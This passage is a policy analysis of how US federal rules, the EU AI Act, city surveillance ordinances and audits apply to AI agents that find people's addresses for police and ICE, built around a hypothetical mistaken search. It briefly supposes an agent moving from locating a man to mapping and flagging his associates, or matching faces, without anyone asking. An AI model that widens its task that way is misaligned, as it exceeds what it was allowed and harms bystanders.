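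Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. Where appropriate, the agency must give people affected by a decision access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, and give users and the public a way to send feedback.

Testing and monitoring are probably the most useful of these practices for an agent, because they could show whether it starts mistaking more people for someone else after the vendor replaces the underlying language model or connects a new database. Appeals would help less, because the woman on Birch Road would first have to learn that software had sent officers to her house. Vought does not require an action log, but wants agencies to develop ways of tracing problems "where possible".

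Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and had to stop using any high-impact AI that did not comply. The chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB and renew it every year. Pilot programmes are also exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. People should be able to opt out of a pilot when possible, and the agency should still apply the practices where practicable.

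Deciding that a system was never high-impact is more convenient for an agency than seeking a waiver. The decision removes all the mandatory practices at once and, unlike a waiver, does not need to be renewed each year.

M-25-21 may cover the skip-tracing contractors better than the purchasing memorandum does. It applies to AI that agencies use or that others use on their behalf, and it has no exclusion for a contractor's incidental use. When AI Solutions 87 runs its agents on names from ICE's list, it seems to be searching on ICE's behalf, though ICE could again argue that it ordered only addresses. Like the purchasing memorandum, M-25-21 excludes AI in national security systems.

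Only the government can enforce these rules. OMB can ask agencies to report on their compliance, but Vought states that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so nobody could sue ICE simply for skipping an impact assessment.

### The public inventory

Outsiders can follow some of this through the use-case inventory. Under the Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies describe the problem each system addresses and the system's output, vendor, data and impact category. They must include AI that a third party developed or bought for them. They may withhold details that freedom-of-information law protects from disclosure, but they may not withhold details to avoid embarrassment.

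Agencies must answer the questions about testing, impact assessments, monitoring, fail-safes and appeals only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed. ELITE's entry therefore shows what DHS bought and why DHS exempted it, but not whether anyone measured how often the extracted addresses are wrong.

The inventory also has a field for the type of AI, with "agentic AI" as one option. An online *Glossary* to the DHS inventory defines this as AI that can take autonomous actions in the real world with limited human oversight. The label could help journalists and legislators find agents among hundreds of entries, but it triggers no extra safeguards. An agency could also easily avoid it. If an officer checks every address, the agency could argue that human oversight is not limited and select "generative AI" instead, even though the software chose every search.

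The entries would be much more informative about agents if OMB also asked which databases each system can search and whether it keeps an action log.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that most agencies' early AI inventories were incomplete or inaccurate. The DHS inspector general reported in February 2025 that the department had initially omitted 66 uses from its inventory, including ICE's facial recognition system, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

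### The principal-basis test

DHS presumed that ELITE, ICE's tool for collecting and scoring addresses, was high-impact and then decided it was not. DHS reasons that the AI only produces addresses in a standard format and that ERO officers review and validate them before acting. DHS also says that enforcement decisions rest on a full investigation, in which people also check the sources behind the AI's output.

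The part of this reasoning that other agencies could most easily copy is the appeal to human review:

1. An officer reviews each lead before acting on it.
2. A lead that an officer has reviewed is not a principal basis for the action.
3. The safeguards apply only to AI whose output is a principal basis.
4. Therefore the safeguards do not apply.

Vought's definition restricts the safeguards in this way. The published evidence on ELITE does not settle whether officers review every lead.

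Leads may still be a principal basis for officers' actions even if officers review every one. Vought writes that AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", and recognises risks from AI that "merely informs" a decision. M-25-21 also requires human oversight for high-impact AI, along with other safeguards. If oversight alone removed a system from that category, an agency could avoid the other safeguards by providing oversight.

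DHS has a better argument, which is that the AI contributes little. If a language model copies an address from a warrant and an officer then checks the warrant and finds the same address, the officer is relying on the warrant, and the software has only saved some reading. Similarly, a satnav directs officers to a house but isn't a principal basis for an arrest. Vought notes that an agency can use AI within a high-impact activity without the AI's output being a principal basis for any decision.

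Vought's definition covers actions as well as decisions, and a visit to a house is an action. Software that supplies the address can therefore fall under the definition, even though the address has no bearing on whether ICE may deport someone, which depends on the law and the person's immigration history. A visit to a wrong address affects the privacy, and possibly the liberty, of people who have nothing to do with the case. The definition also refers to "a" principal basis, so there can be more than one. A warrant can be a principal basis for arresting a man while a software-generated address is a principal basis for looking for him at his sister's house.

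A reasonable test is whether the officer would still have good grounds for going to that house without the software's answer. An officer who has read the address in the warrant would, but one who has only seen a pin on ELITE's map would not. DHS's exemption is therefore sound as long as officers routinely open the source documents. DHS has not published evidence on whether they do, so it should have kept the presumption, which exists to settle doubtful cases in favour of the safeguards.

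Even a high-impact ruling might not have covered all of ELITE. M-25-21 applies to the functions that use AI, not the whole information system around them, and its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The language model that extracts addresses is clearly AI, but the formula behind the confidence scores may not be.

DHS's stronger argument would not work for an agent like the one in the Reyes search. No document states that Daniel Reyes lives at 212 Birch Road. The agent inferred it from several sources and a mistaken link. An officer could not check the conclusion by opening one page and would have to repeat much of the investigation. Vought also recognises risks where it is not apparent that a decision took place, for instance when AI performs a background task. Treating two men as one was such a decision. An agency that wanted to exempt such an agent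 would have to rely on the weaker argument, which is based on human review.

### How DHS has used the categories

DHS published its 2025 AI inventory in January 2026. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that DHS classed 51 active uses as high-impact and 108 as not high-impact. DHS presumed another 46 to be high-impact but then exempted them. It therefore exempted 47 per cent of the 97 uses that were high-impact or presumed to be. FedScoop's figures add up to 205 uses, while Nextgov counted 238 in the same inventory, apparently because it included some that were not active. Nextgov counted 86 uses in law enforcement, 35 of which DHS classed as high-impact.

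The number of exemptions does not prove that DHS abused the process, because the list of presumed uses is broad and some of the systems it covers probably do play only a supporting role. But DHS gave that kind of reason for most of the 46, as it did for ELITE. FedScoop quotes Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution calling the definition "a pretty high definitional bar". The inventory has too little detail for outsiders to judge which exemptions are justified.

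Even when an agency accepted that a system was high-impact, it could use the system before the safeguards were ready. In May 2025, a month after Vought signed M-25-21, ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) began using Mobile Fortify, an app that compares faces and fingerprints with government records. DHS classed it as high-impact. In January 2026, ICE officers were using the app in the field, but ICE had not finished its impact assessment or monitoring plans and had no suitable fail-safe or appeal process. That month, 404 Media reported testimony that the app had returned two wrong names for the same detained woman.

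The Justice Department was also behind on required impact assessments. FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reports that the FBI listed 50 AI uses for 2025, nine of them high-impact, and had not completed the assessments.

DHS updated its inventory in July 2026, three months after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had generally filled in the missing information about safeguards and had also changed the status of several systems.

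| System | Change between January and July 2026 | Reason reported |
|---|---|---|
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity (CBP) | High-impact to exempt; DHS erased the safeguards information | None |
| Consular Consolidated Database (visa screening) | High-impact to exempt | It is an advanced search function and not a principal basis for decisions |
| License Plate Capture and Analysis (ICE) | Back to a pilot; DHS removed the safeguards information | None |
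| Hurricane Score (ICE) | Retired | None |
| AI-assisted résumé screening (ICE) | Retired | None |
| Answer Engine (Transportation Security Administration) | Raised to high-impact | None |

The licence-plate tool is the closest of these to a people-finding agent. ICE had used it since September 2025, and its safeguards were still "in progress" in January. Because the tool is a pilot, ICE can keep using it without following the mandatory practices. The inventory does not show how ICE limited the pilot's scale or duration, and drivers have no obvious way to opt out.

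The Hurricane Score is the strongest example of a system that the rule may have stopped. ICE had used this software since February 2019 to rate people it was monitoring in the community instead of detaining. Scores ran from one to five, with higher scores for people predicted to be more likely to disappear. DHS classed it as high-impact, so it had to meet the April deadline, and ICE had retired it by July.

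The timing of the retirements is consistent with M-25-21 having caused them, but there are other explanations. Wirtschafter guessed that the score had not helped ICE as intended. The résumé tool also disappeared after the deadline, but by then ICE's hiring and vetting were under heavy scrutiny. No reason was stated for either retirement, so the public record does not show that M-25-21 stopped any DHS system.

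The rule did make DHS disclose more. The July inventory showed that ICE had been using a translation tool in immigration interviews since June 2025, although in January DHS had listed it as not yet deployed. But DHS disclosed less about the systems it exempted. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that when DHS decides a system is less risky than it first thought, "the file gets thinner". For example, DHS published no justification for exempting the CBP identity app, although M-25-21 requires a public summary of the justification.

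### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act instead lists high-risk uses in Annex III and classifies a system by its intended purpose. For the police, the list includes assessing the reliability of evidence, assessing the risk that someone will offend, and profiling people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes. For migration authorities, it includes assessing the risk that a person poses and "detecting, recognising or identifying" people.

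The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) almost directly rejects the argument that a vendor can take a system out of the high-risk category simply by requiring a person to check its output. The reason given is that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose. The guidelines are still a draft and would not bind the courts, but they are the clearest indication so far of how the Commission reads the Act.

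Article 6(3) makes an exception for systems that do not materially influence decisions. It covers narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work that a person has already finished, checks for patterns in past decisions, and preparatory tasks. The Commission reads the exception narrowly. The vendor of a people-finding agent might expect to qualify because preparatory tasks can include searching and linking records. General background information for an official can be preparatory, but a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case cannot.

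The exception never covers a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as health, behaviour, location or movements. Looking up a recorded address would not normally count as profiling, because profiling must involve some prediction, assessment or judgement.

The Commission also assesses combinations of software as a whole, including AI agents that work through linked actions. In one of its examples, which resembles ELITE, an AI system produces group statistics and a separate non-AI program uses them to flag individual travellers. The combination is high-risk even though neither part is high-risk alone. By the same reasoning, if ELITE as a whole had a purpose listed in Annex III, a European vendor could not treat its address extraction separately from its confidence scores. Outsourcing would not avoid the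 high-risk classification either, because the Commission includes systems that private companies use on an authority's behalf.

European vendors decide whether they qualify for the exception, much as DHS decides whether its own systems are high-impact. But the vendors must document their decision and register the system, and a supervisory authority can overrule them and fine them. In the American process, no outside authority has comparable power over DHS.

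Article 27 of the Act requires public bodies to assess how most high-risk systems could affect fundamental rights before first using them. The assessment must describe how the body will use the system, which groups it may affect, what could harm them, and who will oversee the system and handle complaints. The public body then notifies the supervisory authority. The American impact assessment covers similar topics but focuses more on costs and benefits, and someone who works for the agency reviews it.

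The European duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, which is a large practical weakness. For the uses in Annex III, they were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The regulation attributes the need for changes partly to delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision. Systems already on the market by the new date have a grace period, which lasts until 2030 for those intended for public authorities.

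### Classifying the Reyes search

Under M-25-21, the agent that looked for Daniel Reyes should count as high-impact. ICE would have to presume so because the agent tracked a car and searched social media to locate a man. The address it gave was also the only reason to visit Birch Road. ICE could exempt the agent by citing the analyst who receives the address and the officers who decide whether to go there. That would be a poor reading of the memo's definition, but DHS has accepted similar reasoning for many other systems, and only OMB or DHS could overturn the exemption.

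In Europe the answer would depend on why the authorities wanted Reyes. If police were looking for him as a burglary suspect, the agent's work would look like profiling in a criminal investigation, because it combined personal data to infer where he lived and so evaluated his location and movements. Such profiling is high-risk and cannot qualify for the exception.

The Commission does not treat ordinary licence-plate readers as profiling because they focus on vehicles. A vendor could cite this position, but the agent used the readings to draw a conclusion about a man. The vendor would have a better argument if Reyes were a convict who had failed to report to prison, since the profiling entry covers detecting, investigating and prosecuting crimes but does not mention carrying out sentences.

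If an immigration authority wanted to deport him, which is closer to ICE's case, the entries for law enforcement would not normally apply, because deportation is usually an administrative matter. The entry on risk assessment would cover the Hurricane Score, which rated people, but not the agent's score of 94, which rated an address. That leaves the entry on detecting, recognising or identifying people. Deciding that two records belong to one man is identification in the ordinary sense. The Commission also says that the type of sensor is not decisive and that the entry includes systems that track people so that officers can intercept them.

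The vendor would argue that the authority already knew whom it wanted and used the agent only to find his address. The Commission's examples give this argument some support. They involve facial recognition at borders, surveillance towers, ships, vehicle scanners and detention centres, where the software detects people who are physically present. None involves tracing someone through databases. The rule on profiling would not settle the question, because it removes the exception only for systems that already fall under one of the listed uses.

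The same agent could therefore be high-risk when police use it to find a burglar but not when an immigration authority uses it to find a migrant, although the mistake at Birch Road would be the same. The difference would matter for any later investigation of the error, because the Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and requires authorities that use them to keep any logs they control for at least six months. It does not explicitly require a record of every search, but a log that omitted the Ohio filter would be of little use in explaining how the agent confused the two men.

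## City and state surveillance laws

The federal risk rules do not apply to city police departments. Some cities have surveillance ordinances, which require elected officials to approve surveillance technology and the rules for its use. By 2021, at least fifteen jurisdictions had passed such a law or a weaker version, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York group that campaigns against police surveillance.

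### From a request to a vote

One of the most detailed ordinances is Oakland's, as revised by Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021). If Oakland's police wanted an AI agent, they would have to go through these steps:

1. City staff notify the Privacy Advisory Commission, which advises the council, before they seek money or proposals.
2. Staff write an impact report. It covers how the technology works, its data sources, any scores or algorithms, the alternatives, and other governments' experience with it.
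3. Staff draft a use policy, with the permitted uses and the rules for access, retention, sharing, training and audits.
4. The commission reviews both documents at a public meeting and recommends that the council adopt, change or reject the policy.
5. The council votes in public. It may approve the technology only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal will safeguard civil liberties, and that no cheaper or less harmful alternative would work as well.
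6. Staff report every year on use, sharing, complaints, costs and results. The council then repeats its assessment and can end the use.

Seattle, San Francisco and San Diego also require a council vote. San Diego's council adopted its *Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology ("TRUST") Ordinance* in 2022 and amended it in 2024.

These steps apply only if the product meets the definition of surveillance technology. Seattle City Council's *Ordinance 125376* (2017) covers devices and software "designed or primarily intended to be used for the purpose of surveillance". It defines surveillance as watching or analysing where "identifiable individuals" go and what they do, in a way likely to raise concerns about civil liberties or racial equity. Oakland's law covers technology "used, designed, or primarily intended" to collect, analyse or share information that can be linked to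 a person or group.

Because Oakland's law has the extra word "used", it could cover agents that Seattle's does not. A general office assistant that can search the web is not designed for surveillance, so Seattle's law might not cover it even if detectives used it to find people, whereas Oakland's would.

Seattle's 2013 law covered only equipment. The police then acquired two software tools for monitoring social media, Geofeedia and Babel Street, and the council cited public concern about them when it extended the law to software in 2017.

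For the agent in the Reyes search, Oakland's impact report would have to list the data broker, the licence-plate readings and the social media posts. A council member might then ask what happens when two men share a name. The report could not mention the Ohio filter, because the agent chose it during the search. The annual report might come closer to covering it, since Oakland requires a breakdown of the data sources to which staff applied the software. That breakdown would be hard to compile without logs of the agent's actions.

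The cities also differ in what happens when a department breaks the rules. In Oakland, anyone can ask a court to stop a violation. A person whose information the city obtained or used unlawfully can claim damages of at least $1,000 or $100 per day of the violation, whichever is greater, and the city pays the legal costs of a plaintiff who wins. Seattle's chief technology officer must order a department that breaks the rules to stop using the technology. Under the 2017 text of Seattle's law, a resident could sue only over an injury caused by a material violation, and only after giving the city 90 days to respond. The resident could obtain a court order but no damages.

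### New York's disclosure law

New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires the New York City Police Department (NYPD) to disclose its surveillance technologies but does not require a vote to approve them. The NYPD must publish a proposed policy 90 days before it uses a new technology. The public has 45 days to comment, and the police commissioner must consider the comments before publishing the final policy. The city's Department of Investigation audits the policies. When the NYPD enhances an existing technology, it only has to write an addendum to the earlier policy.

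In 2023 the NYPD introduced a robot dog, a patrol robot, a device that attaches GPS trackers to moving cars, a fingerprint app and an augmented reality app, without writing a new policy for any of them. City & State (2024) reported that the NYPD considered new tools of this kind "enhancements" of technologies it had already disclosed. The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024) accepted that argument for four of the five, though it found their policies incomplete. It rejected the argument for the robot dog, which the NYPD had included in its security camera policy.

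When an officer points a phone at a building, the augmented reality app shows what police databases hold about that location. The investigators agreed that the app was an enhancement covered by the policy on portable electronic devices. The NYPD could argue that an agent searching the same databases on the same phone is also an enhancement, and so avoid the 90-day wait and the public comments.

The New York City Council tightened the POST Act in 2025 with a package of laws. Local Law 56 requires a policy for each "new and distinct" technology. *Local Law No. 54 of 2025* (New York City Council, 2025) requires the NYPD to give the investigators, every six months, a list of the technologies it has acquired or stopped using. The package also requires disclosure of every outside body that receives data from NYPD surveillance technology, according to *City Council Passes Expanded POST Act Legislative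 Package* (New York City Council, 2025).

The new laws led the NYPD to revise all its policies in February 2026. The New York City Department of Investigation's *Twelfth Annual Report on 26 Publicly Issued Reports* (2026) now lists as "implemented" several recommendations that the police had rejected since 2022. A policy on remote-controlled robots now covers the robot dog.

An agent might still escape oversight. One of the revised policies, NYPD's *Data Analysis Tools* (2026), covers a broad category, and the department could add an agent to it by addendum if it decided that the agent was not "distinct". The six-monthly lists cover technologies that the NYPD has acquired, which may not include a new feature in software it already owns. The updates that investigators had received by early 2026 reported no new technology.

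### What approval laws have achieved

Councils rarely seem to refuse the police. In February 2023, Seattle's council unanimously approved six police technologies, including a tool for analysing location data. According to South Seattle Emerald's *Seattle Has Ignored Concerns Over SPD Use of Surveillance Technologies* (2023), community members complained that the council had not acted on its own advisory group's concerns. The Urbanist reported that the council later approved a street camera pilot that most of the advisory group did not support.

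Seattle's clearest examples of abandoned technology predate the 2017 ordinance. The police switched off a wireless network, which residents feared could track their phones, until the council could approve a privacy policy. The council never approved one, and the city later had the network removed. Use of Geofeedia reportedly ended within months of the public dispute in 2016, according to Madison Park Times' *Seattle Council updating legislation regulating surveillance technology*.

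A count of refusals would leave out any purchases that police abandoned because they expected a difficult hearing, as well as the conditions that councils attach to approvals. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project found large gains in transparency where the laws had worked, but judged in 2021 that it was too early to assess many of them.

Better evidence on compliance comes from San Francisco, whose ordinance dates from 2019. Departments had until December 2019 to propose policies for the surveillance technology they already used. *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025), by auditors in the San Francisco Office of the Controller, reports that the city had 53 approved policies by August 2024, but 31 of the older technologies still had none, and 22 of those belonged to the police. Departments could keep using the old tools while they waited,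 so they had little reason to hurry, and the city had only one full-time employee running the process. The advocacy group Secure Justice took legal action over the missing policies in July 2024.

The auditors sampled annual reports on twelve technologies. All had arrived on time, but some had almost no content. In its report on its drones, the fire department said only that it had used them "according to policy". The San Francisco police reported how many alerts their gunshot detectors had produced, but not how many were correct. San Jose, reporting on the same kind of technology, classed 64 per cent of alerts as true and 19 per cent as false. An annual report on an agent could easily omit errors too, by counting searches but not wrong addresses.

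California law bars cities from obstructing investigations by sheriffs and district attorneys. In San Francisco, those two offices can exempt a tool from most of the process by certifying that compliance would obstruct their investigations. The sheriff has exempted 22 technologies and the district attorney 26, including location tracking and tools that collect data from websites. The district attorney's investigators could probably start using an agent without a vote, even if the police could not.

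### Proposition E and the police case

San Francisco's voters weakened the ordinance in March 2024 by passing Proposition E. The police may now use a new surveillance technology for a year before they submit a policy to the Board of Supervisors, the city's council. They can then keep using it unless the Board votes to disapprove the policy. Mission Local (2024) described the purpose as making it easier to experiment. In December 2024 the Board also reduced how often departments must report, from once a year to once every two years.

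In San Francisco, the police keep a new tool if elected officials do nothing. Oakland, by contrast, must stop using a tool that predates its ordinance if the advisory commission misses its deadline and the council then fails to approve the tool within four meetings.

The police have good reason to complain about delay. San Francisco took two years after passing its ordinance to approve its first policy, and even a well-prepared request can take a long time. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Police Surveillance Technology Policy for Electronic Location Tracking Devices* covers GPS trackers that officers fire at cars. The city's technology committee recommended the policy on 19 September 2024, the police started a pilot in October, and the Board gave final approval on 7 April 2026, by nine votes to one. Without Proposition E, officers would have waited more than eighteen months after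 the committee's recommendation for a device that can replace a dangerous car chase. But the Board might have voted sooner if the police had been unable to use the trackers in the meantime.

San Francisco's police credit their expanded surveillance technology with a 30 per cent fall in crime in 2025, according to Xpress Magazine's *Surveillance City*. Crime has been falling across the country, so the figure does not show how much the technology contributed.

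Seattle, Oakland and San Francisco all allow the use of unapproved technology when someone's life is in danger, so an agent could help to find a kidnapped child on the day the police obtained it. San Francisco's police must then stop using it within seven days and report to the Board within sixty. They had filed six reports by the time of the audit, two of them late.

The auditors recommended that San Francisco base its review process on risk, a better way to address the delay than exempting the police. The city applied the same process to a device that anonymously counts people entering a park as to a drone capable of facial recognition. San Jose sends only high-risk uses to its council. It rates a use as riskier if it has punitive effects, involves identifying data, or happens without notice or consent. A people-finding agent would rank high on all three. San Francisco's Board rejected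 the recommendation, replying that the technology committee already took a risk-based approach in practice.

A pilot can be useful if it produces evidence. The order that began the GPS tracker pilot required a report after each use. A similar order for an AI agent could require officers to record whether the person they were looking for lived at the address the agent gave.

### Bans on particular technologies

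A few cities have banned some technologies outright. In June 2020, Santa Cruz, California, an early user of software that predicted where crimes would happen, became the first American city to ban predictive policing. Oakland followed in 2021 with a ban on algorithms that use existing data to forecast where or when crime will happen, or which people are "likely to be connected to a crime".

Oakland's ban would probably not cover an agent that looks for a wanted man's home, because the agent predicts an address rather than a crime. If the same agent also mapped his associates and flagged those who had probably helped him, the ban should apply. An agent could move from the first task to the second without anyone asking it to.

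Oakland also bans face recognition, with an exception for information that staff receive by accident. If an officer asks an agent for an address and the agent matches faces in family photographs, the city could argue that the exception applies because nobody requested the match. But staff would still have to destroy the result as soon as they discovered it, and report the incident. They would probably discover it only by reading the action log. Disabling face matching before anyone uses the agent would be safer.

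### When an agent arrives in a software update

A police department may never buy an agent separately, because the vendor of its records system or licence-plate software can add one in an update. Whether the council can then review the software again depends on how the local law treats new capabilities.

| City | What the law requires when approved technology gains a new capability |
|---|---|
| Seattle | An updated impact report, if the change is material |
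| Oakland | Council approval, if staff will use the technology for a new purpose or in a new manner |
| San Francisco | Board approval for a new purpose or manner, but the police can start first and submit a policy within a year |
| New York | An addendum for an enhancement; a full policy if the technology is "new and distinct" |

Seattle's ordinance seems to cover adding an AI agent to existing surveillance software. It requires an updated report for "any material change in surveillance capabilities, such as through technology upgrades", but not for routine patches. An agent that chooses its own searches and decides which records belong to one person should count as a material change, because the old software did neither.

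But city staff make that judgement first, and they seem to interpret "material" narrowly. Seattle Information Technology's *2026 Second Quarter Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2026) covers 104 technologies and projects, and only one, the fire department's drones, needed a new impact report. Staff classed thirteen police requests as surveillance technology but required no new report for any of them. Two were exempt, and staff treated the other eleven as covered by earlier approvals. Many were simple replacements, such as cameras and laptops, but one was Passware Kit Ultimate, which breaks encryption on computers and phones. The report describes it as similar to extraction tools that the city had already approved. Staff could similarly reason that an agent only speeds up searches that detectives already make.

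The council can overrule such decisions and has considered material changes before, including one to the police's tracking devices in June 2025. But the reviews begin when staff ask to acquire something. If a vendor switches on an agent in software the city already has, there may be no request to review.

Oakland's wording is stronger. Staff need approval to use existing technology "for a purpose, in a manner, or in a location not previously approved". Police records systems are normally exempt unless someone has modified them "to become or include" surveillance technology, so adding a people-finding agent would end the exemption.

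### When a contractor does the searching

Seattle's law also applies when a department directs an outside company to "acquire or operate surveillance technology on the City's behalf". If Seattle's police hired a company to run its agents on a list of names, they would need the council's approval. If the police ordered only verified addresses and let the company choose the method, as ICE did with its skip tracers, they could argue that they had not directed anyone to use surveillance technology. The POST Act has a similar weakness because it covers technology operated by the NYPD or at its direction.

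Oakland's law comes closer to filling this gap. The city needs council approval for any written agreement with an outside body to use surveillance technology "or the information it provides". Such information includes an address found by a contractor's AI agent, no matter who chose the agent. San Francisco similarly requires approval for agreements under which an outside party regularly supplies data from surveillance technology.

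Oakland exempts people who give the police information for a criminal investigation. The exemption makes sense for a shopkeeper with a video of a robbery. A paid skip tracer might try to rely on it too, but if it applied to paid skip tracers, the rule on agreements would cover almost nothing.

### When ICE searches a city's data

No city can require ICE to file an impact report or forbid it to buy an AI agent. Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting local law, and states and cities may not regulate the federal government's operations. But the Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that the federal government may not order local officers to carry out a federal programme. A city can therefore refuse to help ICE, and can decide what data it collects, how long it keeps them and who may search them.

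A federal statute bars cities from restricting the exchange of information about a person's immigration status. In 2019 a federal appeals court interpreted the statute narrowly and upheld California's limits on sharing other personal information, such as home addresses, with immigration authorities. Courts in other regions may disagree. A valid subpoena or court order can still compel a city to hand over data, and Seattle's ordinance makes an exception for both.

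The ordinances give councils some control over voluntary sharing. Seattle's impact report must name the outside bodies that will receive data and explain why they need it. Oakland's council must approve data-sharing agreements. But these rules bind the city, not ICE. They also cannot stop an officer in another city who has lawful access to the shared data from running a search as a favour to ICE.

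The contracts with Flock Safety became the main test of these powers in 2025 and 2026. Flock sells licence-plate cameras and runs a network through which police departments can search one another's readings. Several cities ended or tried to end their contracts, mostly over federal access:

- Denver's council unanimously rejected an extension in May 2025. The mayor kept the cameras running through smaller extensions that did not need a council vote.
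- Austin let its licence-plate programme lapse at the end of June 2025, after residents and council members raised concerns about privacy and immigration enforcement.
- Evanston, Illinois, moved to end its contract in August 2025, after a state audit found that Flock had given US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois data.
- Santa Cruz's council voted to end its contract in January 2026, after learning that agencies outside California had been able to search its readings.
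- Mountain View, California, switched off its cameras in February 2026. The police chief made that decision after discovering that outside agencies had searched the city's data without permission.

Police elsewhere objected that the cameras help them recover stolen cars and find suspects, and Denver's police credited the cameras with many arrests. Those benefits are plausible, but a city can keep some of them while blocking outside searches and deleting readings quickly. Denver's experience shows that a council's refusal may achieve little if the mayor can renew a contract in smaller pieces.

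Limits on data can work even if nobody outside the agency knows how an agent searches. The agent in the Reyes search chose Birch Road because a camera had recorded the same car there on six weekends. If the camera's owner had deleted readings after a few days, the agent could not have found that pattern. If a city had owned the camera and blocked federal searches, ICE's contractor would have needed another source. It might have found one, because data brokers sell licence-plate readings from private cameras.

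### What state laws add

A state law can cover every police department in the state, as well as the sheriffs and district attorneys whom a city cannot fully control. California has restricted the sharing of licence-plate data since 2016, and its attorney general interprets the law as barring local police from sharing the data with federal agencies or other states. In October 2025 the attorney general sued the city of El Cajon for doing so. Illinois prohibits using licence-plate data for immigration enforcement.

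Virginia's law on plate readers took effect in July 2025. It requires police to delete most readings after 21 days, restricts sharing and makes departments adopt a policy. Carscoops reported on a survey by the state's Crime Commission in which 26 agencies that used plate readers said they had no policy, and 14 more were still writing one. Another 110 agencies, about 30 per cent of those in the state, did not answer. The commission's chair planned to write to them and demand corrections. San Francisco was therefore not the only place where policies were missing.

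State laws on police AI have focused mostly on written reports. A 2025 Utah law requires police to have a policy on generative AI and to disclose its use in reports. Since January 2026, California has required officers to label reports written with the help of AI. Departments there must also keep the first draft and a record of who used the AI and which video or audio it drew on.

If an officer used AI to write up the visit to Birch Road, California's rule would let a lawyer compare the final report with the draft. It would not require the department to keep a record of the searches that led the officer there. A legislature could extend the rule to agents by requiring police to keep a log of the actions an agent took to find any address they visit.

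## Audits of policing software and of search logs

Surveillance laws often require police departments to report on their own tools, but a department can put very little information in such a report. In an audit, someone who did not run the software checks the records.

### Results, fairness and use

An audit of results checks whether the software's output was correct, an audit of fairness checks whom the software singled out, and an audit of use checks who searched for what, and why. An agency can pass one and fail another. For example, an AI agent might return the correct address to a deputy who is looking for a former girlfriend, and that search would pass an audit of results but fail an audit of use.

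| Audit | Who can order it | What auditors need | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results | The agency, an inspector general, a comptroller or a legislature | The software's outputs and a separate record of what officers found | Penalties under the contract, a retest, or non-renewal |
| Fairness | The same bodies; journalists and researchers can do it if they get the data | Outputs for everyone the software selected, with their race, age or neighbourhood | New selection rules, or the end of the programme |
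| Use | Police supervisors, state officials, or the city that owns the data; journalists can do it through records requests | A log of every search, with the user, time and reason | Discipline, loss of access, or prosecution |

Auditors can seldom impose these consequences themselves. They publish findings, and a police chief, mayor or council decides what to do about them.

### LASER and PredPol in Los Angeles

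The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) began Operation LASER in 2011 to reduce gun violence. Analysts mapped zones for extra patrols, and each police area kept a list of at least twelve "chronic offenders". A points system ranked the candidates, with five points for gang membership, for example, and one for each police contact involving a gun. The department also used PredPol, a commercial program that predicted where vehicle crime would happen in the next twelve hours.

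According to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime*, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a campaign group, criticised the Los Angeles Police Department's predictive policing in May 2018 and asked the inspector general for a review. The city's civilian Police Commission ordered one that August. The inspector general's staff visited eight police areas, went through the offender database and compared records of where patrol cars had been. They published their findings in *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019).

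Two of the eight areas had ignored the points system, and five took informal suggestions from officers. Of the 637 people in the offender database, 112 had no points. Staff marked a person as active or inactive with a checkbox that stored no date, so the auditors could not work out how long anyone had been on the list.

The database contained 2,250 updates. About a fifth described attempts to find a listed person, often to check on parole or probation, and about 70 per cent of those attempts failed. In 79 entries, officers used the same stock wording to report that they could not find the person. For about half of the updates, the auditors could not tell whether the entry had anything to do with LASER.

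The review included a small fairness audit. The database had no field for race, so the auditors looked it up for each active person. About 53 per cent were Hispanic or Latino and 31 per cent were Black, close to those groups' shares of arrests for violent crime (49 and 34 per cent). This suggests that LASER added little bias of its own, but the comparison could not detect bias in the arrests themselves.

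For PredPol, the auditors tried to compare crime with the hours officers spent in the predicted places. The department had two systems for counting those hours, and they produced very different totals. For 2018, one recorded 3,877 hours in the Devonshire area and the other recorded 901. In Harbor, the figures were 9 and 373. About 74 per cent of visits in January 2019 lasted less than a minute, and the most visited location contained a police building. The auditors gave up on measuring PredPol's effect in any detail.

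### ShotSpotter in Chicago and New York

ShotSpotter uses microphones to detect gunfire. An employee listens to each suspicious sound before the company alerts the police. An alert, like an address supplied by an AI agent, sends officers to a place where they may find nothing.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021. Police recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them and found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556. That is 9.1 per cent of all alerts, as reported, or 10.9 per cent of those with a recorded outcome.

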